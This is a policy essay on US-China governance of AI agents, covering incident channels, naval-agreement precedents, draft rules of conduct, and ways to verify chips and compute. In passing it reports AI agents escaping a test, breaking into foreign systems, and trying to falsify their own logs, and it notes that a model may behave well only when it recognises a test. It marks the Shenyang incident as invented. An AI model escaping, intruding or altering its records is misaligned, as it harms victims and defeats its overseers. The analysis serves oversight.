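A government could hack its rival and then send a false notice apologising for a runaway agent. If the operation depended on staying inside the network, sending the notice would damage it, because the government would have to stop the agent and reveal which machines it had used. The government would lose much less if it had already copied the data it wanted. Notices are therefore better evidence of innocence when an agent has disrupted something than when it has taken data. The rival will also stop believing a government that reports the same kind of "accident" at several defence companies in a year.

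Companies and governments will worry about revealing secrets. Even the short notice about Shenyang reveals how quickly an American company can trace its agents. It also points to a password that American heating companies may not have changed either, so Washington would have to warn them at the same time. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. A fixed form helps because officials can agree on its fields in advance, without time pressure. But it doesn't ease companies' fear of lawsuits or export-control penalties.

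After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Soviet officials then had much more trouble getting anyone to believe what they did disclose. After an AI accident, a government may be silent because it does not yet know what happened. Both governments should therefore be able to answer "not yet known" routinely on the channel, as long as they say when they will send the next message and which companies are checking.

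No design can force a government to answer. Testing the channel and using junior staff make an accidental failure like the one in 2001 less likely, and a second route through the embassies would help if the equipment broke down. A government could still refuse for political reasons, as Beijing did with Austin's call in 2023. A call needs both sides to be willing to talk, but a written notice with the addresses to block and the password to change can reach the heating company even if no minister in Beijing wants to talk to Washington that day.

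## Drafting rules of conduct for agents

An incident channel is useful only after an agent has broken into something. The United States and China could also agree in advance on what agents may not do and what the people who run them owe a foreign victim. The closest model comes from navies, whose ships and aircraft often meet a rival's at close range. Since 1972, some navies have had written rules to keep one officer's bad manoeuvre from being mistaken for an act of war.

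### What the navies agreed

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes over each other's ships. Washington proposed talks in March 1968. Moscow took more than two years to accept, and the two navies signed an agreement on incidents at sea at the Moscow summit of May 1972. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and use agreed signals when they manoeuvred nearby. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, shine lights on their bridges or perform aerobatics above them. A protocol in 1973 also banned mock attacks on civilian ships.

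The agreement's rules covered things that one captain could control and another could see, so both sides could usually recognise a breach. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or stop them from spying. A ship watching another only had to keep a safe distance.

Either navy could complain through its attaché in the other capital, and delegations met every year to go through the complaints. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how these meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States complained of eight incidents around the Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch a Soviet exercise. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that it was the place to raise violations. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social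 events, and the Soviet officers repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their own aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was praising his own department's work and gave no figures. But the American and Russian navies were still holding the annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

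According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China long opposed a similar agreement because it would imply that China and the United States were adversaries, as the Americans and Soviets had been. China had changed its position by November 2014, when the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. The memorandum reused the earlier agreement's ban on mock attacks, along with a signalling code that 21 navies had endorsed that April. The two sides added rules for aircraft in 2015. The memorandum was not binding, and pilots had to follow the air rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", according to The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). Because of that exception, a pilot who flew close under orders would probably not break the rules.

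The American military counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of its aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the decade before, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. American officials then saw a decline over several months. These figures come from only one side, but they suggest that the rules were not working well.

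An article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives several explanations. The Americans and Soviets kept their complaints out of the press, and a Soviet admiral admitted at a review that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. A Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit that about an incident already widely shared on social media. The 1972 agreement also bound the two governments, while the Chinese one is only between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. Above all, China wants foreign forces to leave waters near its coast, and the American admiral Samuel Paparo believed that Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings told NDTV that the signalling code was only meant to prevent accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains.

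Even so, the rules give the two militaries something to discuss. Their officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 to assess how the two sides had followed the rules over the past year (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). Rules for agents will probably have a similar record. They can reduce accidents, but they will not stop an operation that either government has ordered.

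### Why agents are harder to bind than ships

A captain knows the rules and can lose his command for breaking them, but nobody can punish an agent, so a rule has to bind the people who build or run it. Careless wording can also leave machines out of a rule. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it, then struck and destroyed it. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew.

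Most agents belong to private companies, so a government cannot order every agent's operator to follow a rule the way a navy can order every captain. Each government can promise how its own agencies will behave, but for everyone else it can only promise to pass a law and enforce it.

Many agents can also run on copies of the same model, so a fault in that model is present in all of them, whereas one captain's misjudged turn does not affect the rest of the fleet. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Shared faults are faster to correct, however, because a developer can fix every copy on its own computers overnight, while a navy has to retrain its captains one by one.

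### The scientists' red lines

The best-known attempt by American and Chinese experts to write limits for AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

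- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The list shows that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on a text, although they could not commit their governments to it. Parts of it are now dated as a code for agents. The line on cyberattacks limits what a system is able to do, and a model that can break into 41 of a company's servers unaided has probably crossed it already. The line on self-improvement depends on what counts as approval now that models write most of the code at leading labs. Rules about conduct would stay useful for longer, because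 a government can forbid an agent to enter a hospital's network even if it can no longer stop agents from having the skill to do so.

Seven such rules are worth drafting. Each must apply to someone who can follow it, and the negotiators would disagree about at least one case under each.

### A human decision before major military action

> Neither country will let an AI system start or widen a major military operation unless a human commander who is free to refuse has decided to do so.

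This rule would put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. So far it consists of Bessent's remarks to CNBC on 20 November, as reported by AsiaOne, in which he described it in three different ways. The sentence on AI in Xinhua's account of the meeting is more general.

| Speaker | Words | What they would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | every military decision, however small |
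| Bessent | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | major actions, from start to finish |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | only the start of a major operation |
| Xi, in China's account | AI should always remain "under human control" | all AI, with no mention of the military |

Bessent presented all three as agreed between the two presidents. China's account of the meeting confirms only Xi's general sentence. China has confirmed a specific military limit just once, in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But it has warned more broadly, in a 2021 position paper cited by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. A Chinese official could therefore endorse Bessent's version without contradicting anything Beijing has published, or deny that the agreement exists.

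The armed forces of both countries would have to obey this rule. It is easy to apply to a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile because a person would be too slow, since few people would call that a major operation. It is harder to apply when a general approves an order for an agent to "disrupt" an enemy network, and the agent chooses its own targets and shuts down a port an hour later. A human was involved in the launch, so the operation satisfies Bessent's third version but probably breaks his second. The draft includes the words "or widen" to cover this case.

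Both governments would probably accept a general sentence, since each already says it believes in human control. They are much less likely to define "major" or say how long a commander must think before approving a target. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by AI Safety in China, wants to extend the nuclear statement to more countries and add operational detail, but he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

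### Infrastructure that agents may not touch

> Neither government will use AI agents to disrupt the other's hospitals, water, heating, power or payment systems in peacetime. Each will forbid companies under its control from letting agents enter such systems without the owner's consent.

Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. In 2015, a group of UN experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, and the two governments could build on that norm.

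The half of the rule that covers companies should be easy to accept, because breaking into a hospital is already a crime in both countries. The half that binds the two militaries and intelligence services is harder. Since 2023, American officials have accused a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon of hiding in American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a war. China denies it. The draft would allow an agent to hide in a power company's network as long as it disrupted nothing. A ban on entry would cover this case, but neither military is likely to give up such preparations, especially under an agreement the other side could secretly break. The two governments might well agree on a rule for hospitals, but there is little chance they would agree to a ban on entering power grids.

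Agents may also fail to recognise a protected computer. Those in the invented Shenyang incident did not know they were in a heating system. A public list of protected computers would help honest companies keep their agents out, but it would also give attackers a list of targets. The Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem that hospitals could attach to their computers, much as they paint a cross on the roof. An agent's software could check for such a mark before logging in anywhere. Until something like that exists, a company can at least forbid its agents to use passwords nobody gave them. That rule would have kept the Shenyang agents out of the heating system even though they did not recognise it.

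### A short list of forbidden cyber acts

> Neither government will use or knowingly support AI agents that spread from computer to computer with no working way to stop them, that falsify financial records, or that attack the other country's cyber emergency teams.

Xiao calls rules of this kind a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, but she does not say what should be on it. The ban on attacking emergency teams is another norm the UN experts endorsed in 2015. The ban on uncontrolled spreading resembles the scientists' red line on copying. Governments have a selfish reason to support it, because they cannot reliably aim an agent that spreads uncontrollably.

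The list of banned actions has to leave out ordinary espionage, because both countries spy on each other's networks and would break a ban on using agents for this almost immediately. The 1972 agreement handled the same problem by letting ships watch each other from a safe distance. A similar rule would let agents used for spying copy files but not change settings, delete data or switch anything off.

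Both countries' intelligence services and their contractors would have to obey the rules, and contractors would be the hardest to hold to them. If a private Chinese company sells stolen data to a ministry, or an American contractor writes a worm that leaks, each government can say that it did not "knowingly support" the act. A list of prohibitions can also be read as permitting everything it omits, so it would need a sentence saying that it does not. The ban on uncontrolled spreading has a fair chance of success, but the ban on falsifying financial records has a weaker one, since a government may want to drain the accounts of a terrorist group or a sanctioned bank.

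### Identifying agents and their operators

> A company that lets an agent act on other people's computers must give the agent a signed identifier that the company's government can use to find the operator within an hour.

An agent usually appears only as a network address, with no equivalent of a ship's name, flag and home port. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that others need to deal with it, such as its history of incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) described how to build something similar from the login standards that websites already use. The agent would carry one digital token that identifies its user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that lists what the user has authorised it to do.

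A cryptographic signature makes such an identifier hard to forge. The company keeps a secret key and uses it to sign each request its agent sends, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. On DseWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents overran, anyone could have typed OpenAI's name under a message, but only someone with OpenAI's key could have produced its signature.

An identifier is useful mainly when an agent goes wrong by accident while still running in its usual software. If the Seattle agents had carried one, the technicians in Shenyang would have known at 04:10 whom to call. It helps little with an escaped agent, which may find a route out that skips the signing software. A missing identifier also proves nothing, since criminals will leave it out and spies will steal someone else's key.

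Privacy is the hardest question. If an identifier led directly to a person, Chinese police could use it to find a dissident who had asked an agent to read a banned website. The draft therefore lets a foreign victim see the company's name but leaves the company's own government to identify the customer under its own law. This protects American customers' data from the Chinese government but does not protect people in China.

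There is a reasonable chance that both countries would accept this rule. China already requires real names for many online services, and American companies have a commercial reason to identify their agents, because many websites block automated visitors they do not recognise. The two governments would still have to accept each other's lists of valid keys.

### Keeping records

> An operator must record what its agents were told and what they did on outside systems, and keep the record for at least six months in a place where the agents cannot change it.

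*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, recommends identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The Australian case suggests why a shorter period would be risky. OpenAI found that breach only by searching old runs almost eight weeks later, and might never have found it if it had deleted its records after 30 days.

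The records must also be kept where the agents cannot alter them, since agents tried to falsify theirs in July. This requirement is cheap for a company that runs its own agents, and both governments could accept it with little argument.

The two governments would argue about who may read the records, which contain customers' private messages and companies' secrets. Chinese law forbids anyone to hand data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. An American court could order a company to produce its logs, but Beijing would have no equivalent power to obtain those logs. The governments may therefore well accept a duty to keep records, but they would almost certainly reject a duty to hand them to each other.

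### A duty to stop and help

> A company that learns its agent has entered a foreign system without permission must stop the agent safely, save the evidence and help the system's owner repair the damage.

This rule also comes from maritime law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a captain whose ship has been in a collision must help the other ship and, where possible, give his own ship's name, home port and next port. China has ratified the convention. The United States has not, but it follows the parts it considers customary law, as the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) records. Under the 2015 UN norms, governments should also respond when another country requests help with an attack on its critical infrastructure.

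The duty to obey would fall first on the operator. If it could not stop the agent or did not answer, the duty would pass to the company that rents it computers, and then to the government. The word "safely" matters because switching off an agent at the wrong moment can make things worse. Suppose an agent has closed one valve in a heating system and is about to open another. Stopping it between the two steps may burst a pipe. The owner of the system should decide whether to cut the connection at once or let somebody reverse the change first.

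American companies will have two objections. Their lawyers will fear that helping looks like an admission of fault, so the rule should say it is not. And if the victim is on a US trade blacklist, sending it technical help might require a licence, though the Commerce Department could issue a general exemption for emergency repairs. Of the seven rules, this one probably has the best chance, because a company has to help only after its own agent has caused trouble, and either country could be the next to need help.

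### Testing before an agent gets out

> A developer must test whether a new agent stays within its limits before letting it reach the open internet for any purpose, including further tests.

Both countries already ask for some testing before release, and Xiao lists shared expectations for this testing as one area where they could converge. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

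OpenAI's agents escaped in July during a test of an unreleased model, so the draft rules apply from an agent's first internet access, not from its release. Before then, a developer would run the agent on an imitation network with fake websites, fake passwords and tasks that have no honest solution, and watch whether it tries to get out. This test can catch agents that break rules openly, but a pass is weaker evidence for a model that recognises the imitation, since it could behave well until it reaches the real internet.

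Developers would have to obey the rule under their own country's law, and each government could announce such a rule without much difficulty. The two governments are unlikely to agree on a common pass mark, because American officials would suspect Chinese developers of marking their own work leniently, and Chinese officials would suspect the Americans of choosing a mark that only American models could reach.

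### When anyone can download the model

Identification, record-keeping and the duty to stop work only if a government can find the operator. With an open-weight model, the operator may be a stranger on another continent who has removed the identifier and turned off the logs. The developer cannot stop the agent and often does not know it exists.

Governments could shift the duty to whoever owns the computers. This could work, at least for the largest models, because running one takes many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, as is common. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least 18 of them.

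| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Smallest number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 (a laptop is enough) |

Few criminals own 18 such chips, so most would have to rent them. A cloud company can identify its customers, keep billing and network records, and switch off the machines. But smaller models keep getting better, so a rule that depends on rented chips will cover fewer dangerous agents every year. It also fails against a gang that hijacks a university's computers or rents chips in a country without such a rule.

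Testing is the one duty that still falls on an identifiable developer, and for an open-weight model it is the last chance to catch a problem. Testers should assume that some users will remove the safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests about making biological weapons.

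If a model failed such a test, the logical step would be to withhold its parameters, but negotiators would have trouble agreeing to that. Almost all of China's leading models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to close them as a hidden attempt to limit its competitiveness. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, has likewise said that AI security must not become an all-purpose reason for restricting open-source models. Washington could hardly insist, since its own policy encourages open models and its vetting plan exempts them. It would be more realistic to ask developers to publish what they tested before they release a model, so that hospitals and banks in both countries know what to expect. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two sides to work together to make open models safer, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

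### Whether to write rules now

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would go further than the incident channel. He thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. A channel works better if both governments agree on what is unacceptable. Without red lines, Washington might report an agent in a payment system as a minor technical fault while Beijing treated it as an attack on the economy.

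MacCarthy and Schonander think Triolo's plan "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for" in the next phase of the talks. They say the two sides should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", and would leave red lines until there is more trust. The American think tank CNAS (2024) gives some support to this view. It observes that governments cannot create a norm simply by declaring it, because norms grow out of a shared understanding of proper behaviour. The 2015 pledge on hacking is another reason for caution, because its wording made compliance hard to judge.

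The naval agreements suggest that governments don't need to trust each other before they agree on rules. The Americans and Soviets signed theirs in the middle of the Cold War because their ships were colliding. The annual reviews then gave their officers practice in dealing honestly with each other. But both navies wanted to sail freely across the world's oceans. The United States and China do not share that interest, as the paper *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argued in opposing a similar agreement between them. The useful test for each rule is therefore whether both governments want the same outcome, because trust matters less if they do.

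MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the Lima statement suggests a way to act on this. In their view, each leader thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons whatever the other did, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. They think other understandings could take the same form. Washington and Beijing could each announce, on the same day and in matching words, the rules they would follow anyway. The best candidates are human decisions on major military action, the protection of hospitals and the duty to stop and help. The red line on model theft is a poor candidate because the two governments are still arguing over whether distillation is theft.

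A matching declaration requires little of either side and gives each one wording to quote when it complains. It would also suit Trump, who rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Neither country has to wait for the other. Breaking Defense reported that participants in a drone wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or agreed and then ignored them. The same reasoning supports parallel steps on agents.

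The two governments would then need a yearly meeting like the navies', where they could raise complaints privately. The meeting should take place even when one side has a good reason to cancel.

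## Checking whether the rules are kept

Officials at a yearly meeting on agents would often disagree about what had happened. A naval officer can see another ship cut across his bow, but if Beijing complained that an American lab had let an untested agent onto the internet, the evidence would be in the lab's own records. Verification gives one government ways to check whether the other is keeping an agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether governments can agree on AI at all may depend on verification.

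### What a check has to achieve

A check has to find a breach while there is still time to act. Training a frontier model takes months, so a monthly inspection might catch a forbidden training run. But it would be too slow for agents like those in the invented Shenyang incident, which finished in just over four hours.

Checks must also protect secrets. An inspector who can read everything on a lab's computers will find an undeclared model, but can also copy the declared ones. Neither government would give the other's inspectors that much access.

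False accusations are hard to avoid because most checks will be of people who are keeping the rules. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a year, five of which concern a real breach, and their method catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of honest cases. They would get about 14 alarms, four real and ten false. If they then ran a different kind of check with the same error rates on those 14 cases, about three real alarms and almost no false ones would remain, but about two of the five breaches would go undetected. Inspectors should therefore follow an alarm with another check before accusing anyone.

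Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the job to four claims that an inspector has to confirm:

- the developer's models and their outputs were produced in the way it has declared
- those models have the properties that the rule requires
- the known data centres did nothing except the declared work
- there are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips

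A party that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so a system that checks three of the four claims very well and the fourth poorly is poor overall.

### Finding the chips

Physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This requires no new technology, but inspectors would need permission to enter some of the most closely guarded buildings in either country.

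Several servers in known places could also check a chip's location. Each would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the message being sent proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from that server. However, anyone who extracts the key can defeat the check by having another machine answer from the right place.

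Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because such sites need large and unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

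The 10-megawatt limit is based on one study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it applies only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records help narrow the search. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. But tracking Huawei's chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories, and Beijing would suspect them of gathering information for American export controls.

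### Checking what the chips are doing

After finding a data centre, an inspector still has to learn what it does. In one method, the operator declares each job and the number of chips and hours it took. The inspector then reruns a few randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a small computer cluster that both governments trust. If the results match, the declared jobs were probably real. Power meters on the chips then show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

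The same data centre could also have network taps, devices that record what the chips send to one another. An inspector would compare the recording with the declared jobs. A related design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory. Both sit inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

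They wrote that in November 2024, so those two years have now passed. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found that proposals for international agreements depended on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of a cluster's work without a processor that both sides trust. This removes one of the hardest requirements but does not deal with hidden chips.

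Both sides could check that a developer has tested the model it actually uses by running the test in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code they have both approved. Basic versions of this are nearly ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a determined government. They also warn that the science of testing models is immature, so even if an inspector can be certain that a developer ran a test, the test might prove very little.

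### Asking people

Hundreds of people may know about a large secret project, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. How well both methods work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

Because the two countries are rivals, a Chinese or American engineer who told the other side's inspectors about a secret project would risk being treated as a spy. A whistleblower programme would need both governments to promise in advance that such reports are legal, but a government that planned to cheat would have little reason to keep that promise.

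Each country's intelligence agencies will watch the other country regardless of the agreement. They don't need permission, but they often cannot show their evidence without revealing how they got it. As a result, the US government might be certain of a breach and still be unable to convince anyone else.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | could start now | access to secret sites | miss undeclared sites |
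| Security features in chips | some exist; severe problems unsolved | replacing insecure chips | a rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | need more research | fitting devices; redesigned hardware for the strongest versions | a cheat can probably get around them for now |
| Power meters and repeated jobs | need more research | sensors and separate trusted clusters | small jobs disappear in the margin of error |
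| Whistleblower programmes | ready | legal protection | depend on how many know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | ready | access to staff | some people lie well |
| Intelligence gathering | in use | more hostile than agreed checks | others cannot easily confirm the findings |

### Why agents are harder to check

These methods work best on large, slow activities. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for months. An agent needs far less computing power.

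In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a computer system, adding agents until the replies become too slow. NVIDIA reports that in these tests one of its GB300 chips served 57.5 agents at once, while one of its older H200s served 1.4. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model.

As a cross-check, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or roughly 15 per chip. The estimate is very rough, ranging from 400,000 to 300 million workers. It also measures work against a person's working day instead of counting agents running at once.

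Suppose a country has 10,000 AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them.

| Chip | Agents per chip | On all 10,000 chips | On the 100 chips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.4 | 14,000 | 140 |
| H100 equivalent (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 15 | about 150,000 | about 1,500 |
| GB300 | 57.5 | 575,000 | 5,750 |

Missing 1% of chips would be an excellent result for a rule on training, because nobody trains a frontier model on 100 chips, but it could make a rule on agents useless. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and 13 GB300s could run that many using DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's research model may well have needed more computing per agent, but even at ten times as much, about 120 chips would be enough.

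The figures for the two chips are not quite comparable. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while the testers set up the H200, which may have more room for improvement, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The number of agents per chip will probably rise anyway. NVIDIA reports that its next generation does up to 30 times as much of this work per megawatt as the GB300, though its measurements were still awaiting outside review.

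Small agents do not need a data centre. *AgentServe* (2026) ran three to six at once on a single consumer graphics card. These agents used small models, so they would be much weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. But inspectors will not visit everyone who owns a gaming computer, and few people in either country would want them to.

Most stronger agents run on chips rented from cloud companies, which have records of their use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it. Large providers already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, such as tools to meter each request, trace it to an account or cut off a customer. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the methods and gave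 five the same rating.

These tools therefore help a government police companies and customers at home, but do little to show a rival that it is doing so. The records may also be deleted too soon. In May 2026 OpenAI kept its logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. A rule requiring six months of records would change that, but companies would have to store far more of what ordinary people ask their agents to do, and anyone looking for one stray agent would be searching through the private records of millions of users.

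### Which rules a rival can check

Most of the draft rules for agents govern conduct, which makes checking compliance more manageable. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network leaves traces on the hospital's computers, and the hospital can examine them without anyone's permission. Enforcing a ban on such break-ins therefore doesn't require counting agents, but the check comes after the harm.

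| Rule | When a rival can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the incident channel | now | send test messages and time the replies |
| Give agents a signed identifier | now, for agents that visit its websites | check the signature and ask for the operator |
| Publish tests of open-weight models | now | download the model and repeat the tests |
| Test closed models before they reach the internet | with new tools | confirm that the tested model is the one in use |
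| Limit the size of training runs | partly now, fully with new tools | count chips at large sites; later, check their work |
| Keep agents' records for six months | after an incident | ask for the relevant part and compare it with the victim's logs |
| Stay out of hospitals, power and water | after an incident | examine the victim's computers |
| Commit none of the listed cyber acts | after an incident | trace the attack |
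| Stop the agent and help the victim | after an incident | ask the victim |
| Require a human decision before major military action | after an incident, if ever | rely on intelligence or a later admission |

American experts can test a Chinese open-weight model as thoroughly as its developer can, without visiting China, but they cannot check how people use it. Chinese experts cannot examine a closed American model itself, but the company that runs it can see its customers' requests.

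The military rule is the hardest to check, because no foreign inspector will be present when a commander gives approval, and a government could write the record afterwards. Neither side should therefore base its defences on the other's promise to follow the rule.

### The treaty against premature superintelligence

The most demanding design for verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of stronger AI, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI that is safe.

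The treaty measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and a developer would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

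Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to do 10²⁴ operations. Ten such groups working together over the internet would need only about ten weeks, if they lost no speed by being apart.

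The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods let a developer get more from the same chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce this. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that is doubtful for the smallest sites. Satellites can reliably detect only sites more than 600 times larger than the 16-chip limit, so enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and searches to find a half-million-dollar rack of chips that could be in any office building in the world. The research ban would be even harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, although testing it takes chips. The treaty would also leave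 the 2026 problem of agent safety largely unsolved. Sixteen H200s could serve about 22 large-model agents outside any monitored facility, and many more agents could legally run inside one.

The political objections are stronger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. About a week after the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

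The best argument for drafting such a treaty anyway is that political will can change quickly after a disaster. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to fast international cooperation. Governments that wanted a halt after an AI disaster would have little time to design one. But this is a much stronger argument for preparing the tools than for these particular limits.

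### How much checking modest steps need

This machinery is largely unnecessary for the measures that the two governments are discussing now. Parallel steps do not depend on a rival's promises, and a victim can use its own logs to disprove a false notice about an accident. Insisting on inspections first would only delay these measures.

This is less convincing if a country will test only when it believes its rival is testing too. In that case, detailed reports of failed tests would help, because they are embarrassing to publish and take some effort to invent. Notices also have a gap, because if an agent escapes from a test but never leaves the company's own network, no foreign victim can contradict a government that stays silent.

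The reply fails for any promise that would make a country lose its lead, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed. If both countries adopted it, a lab that secretly skipped the wait would gain months on its rivals, and the violation might leave no victim or visible damage. To detect it, the governments would need the chip-based tools that are not ready.

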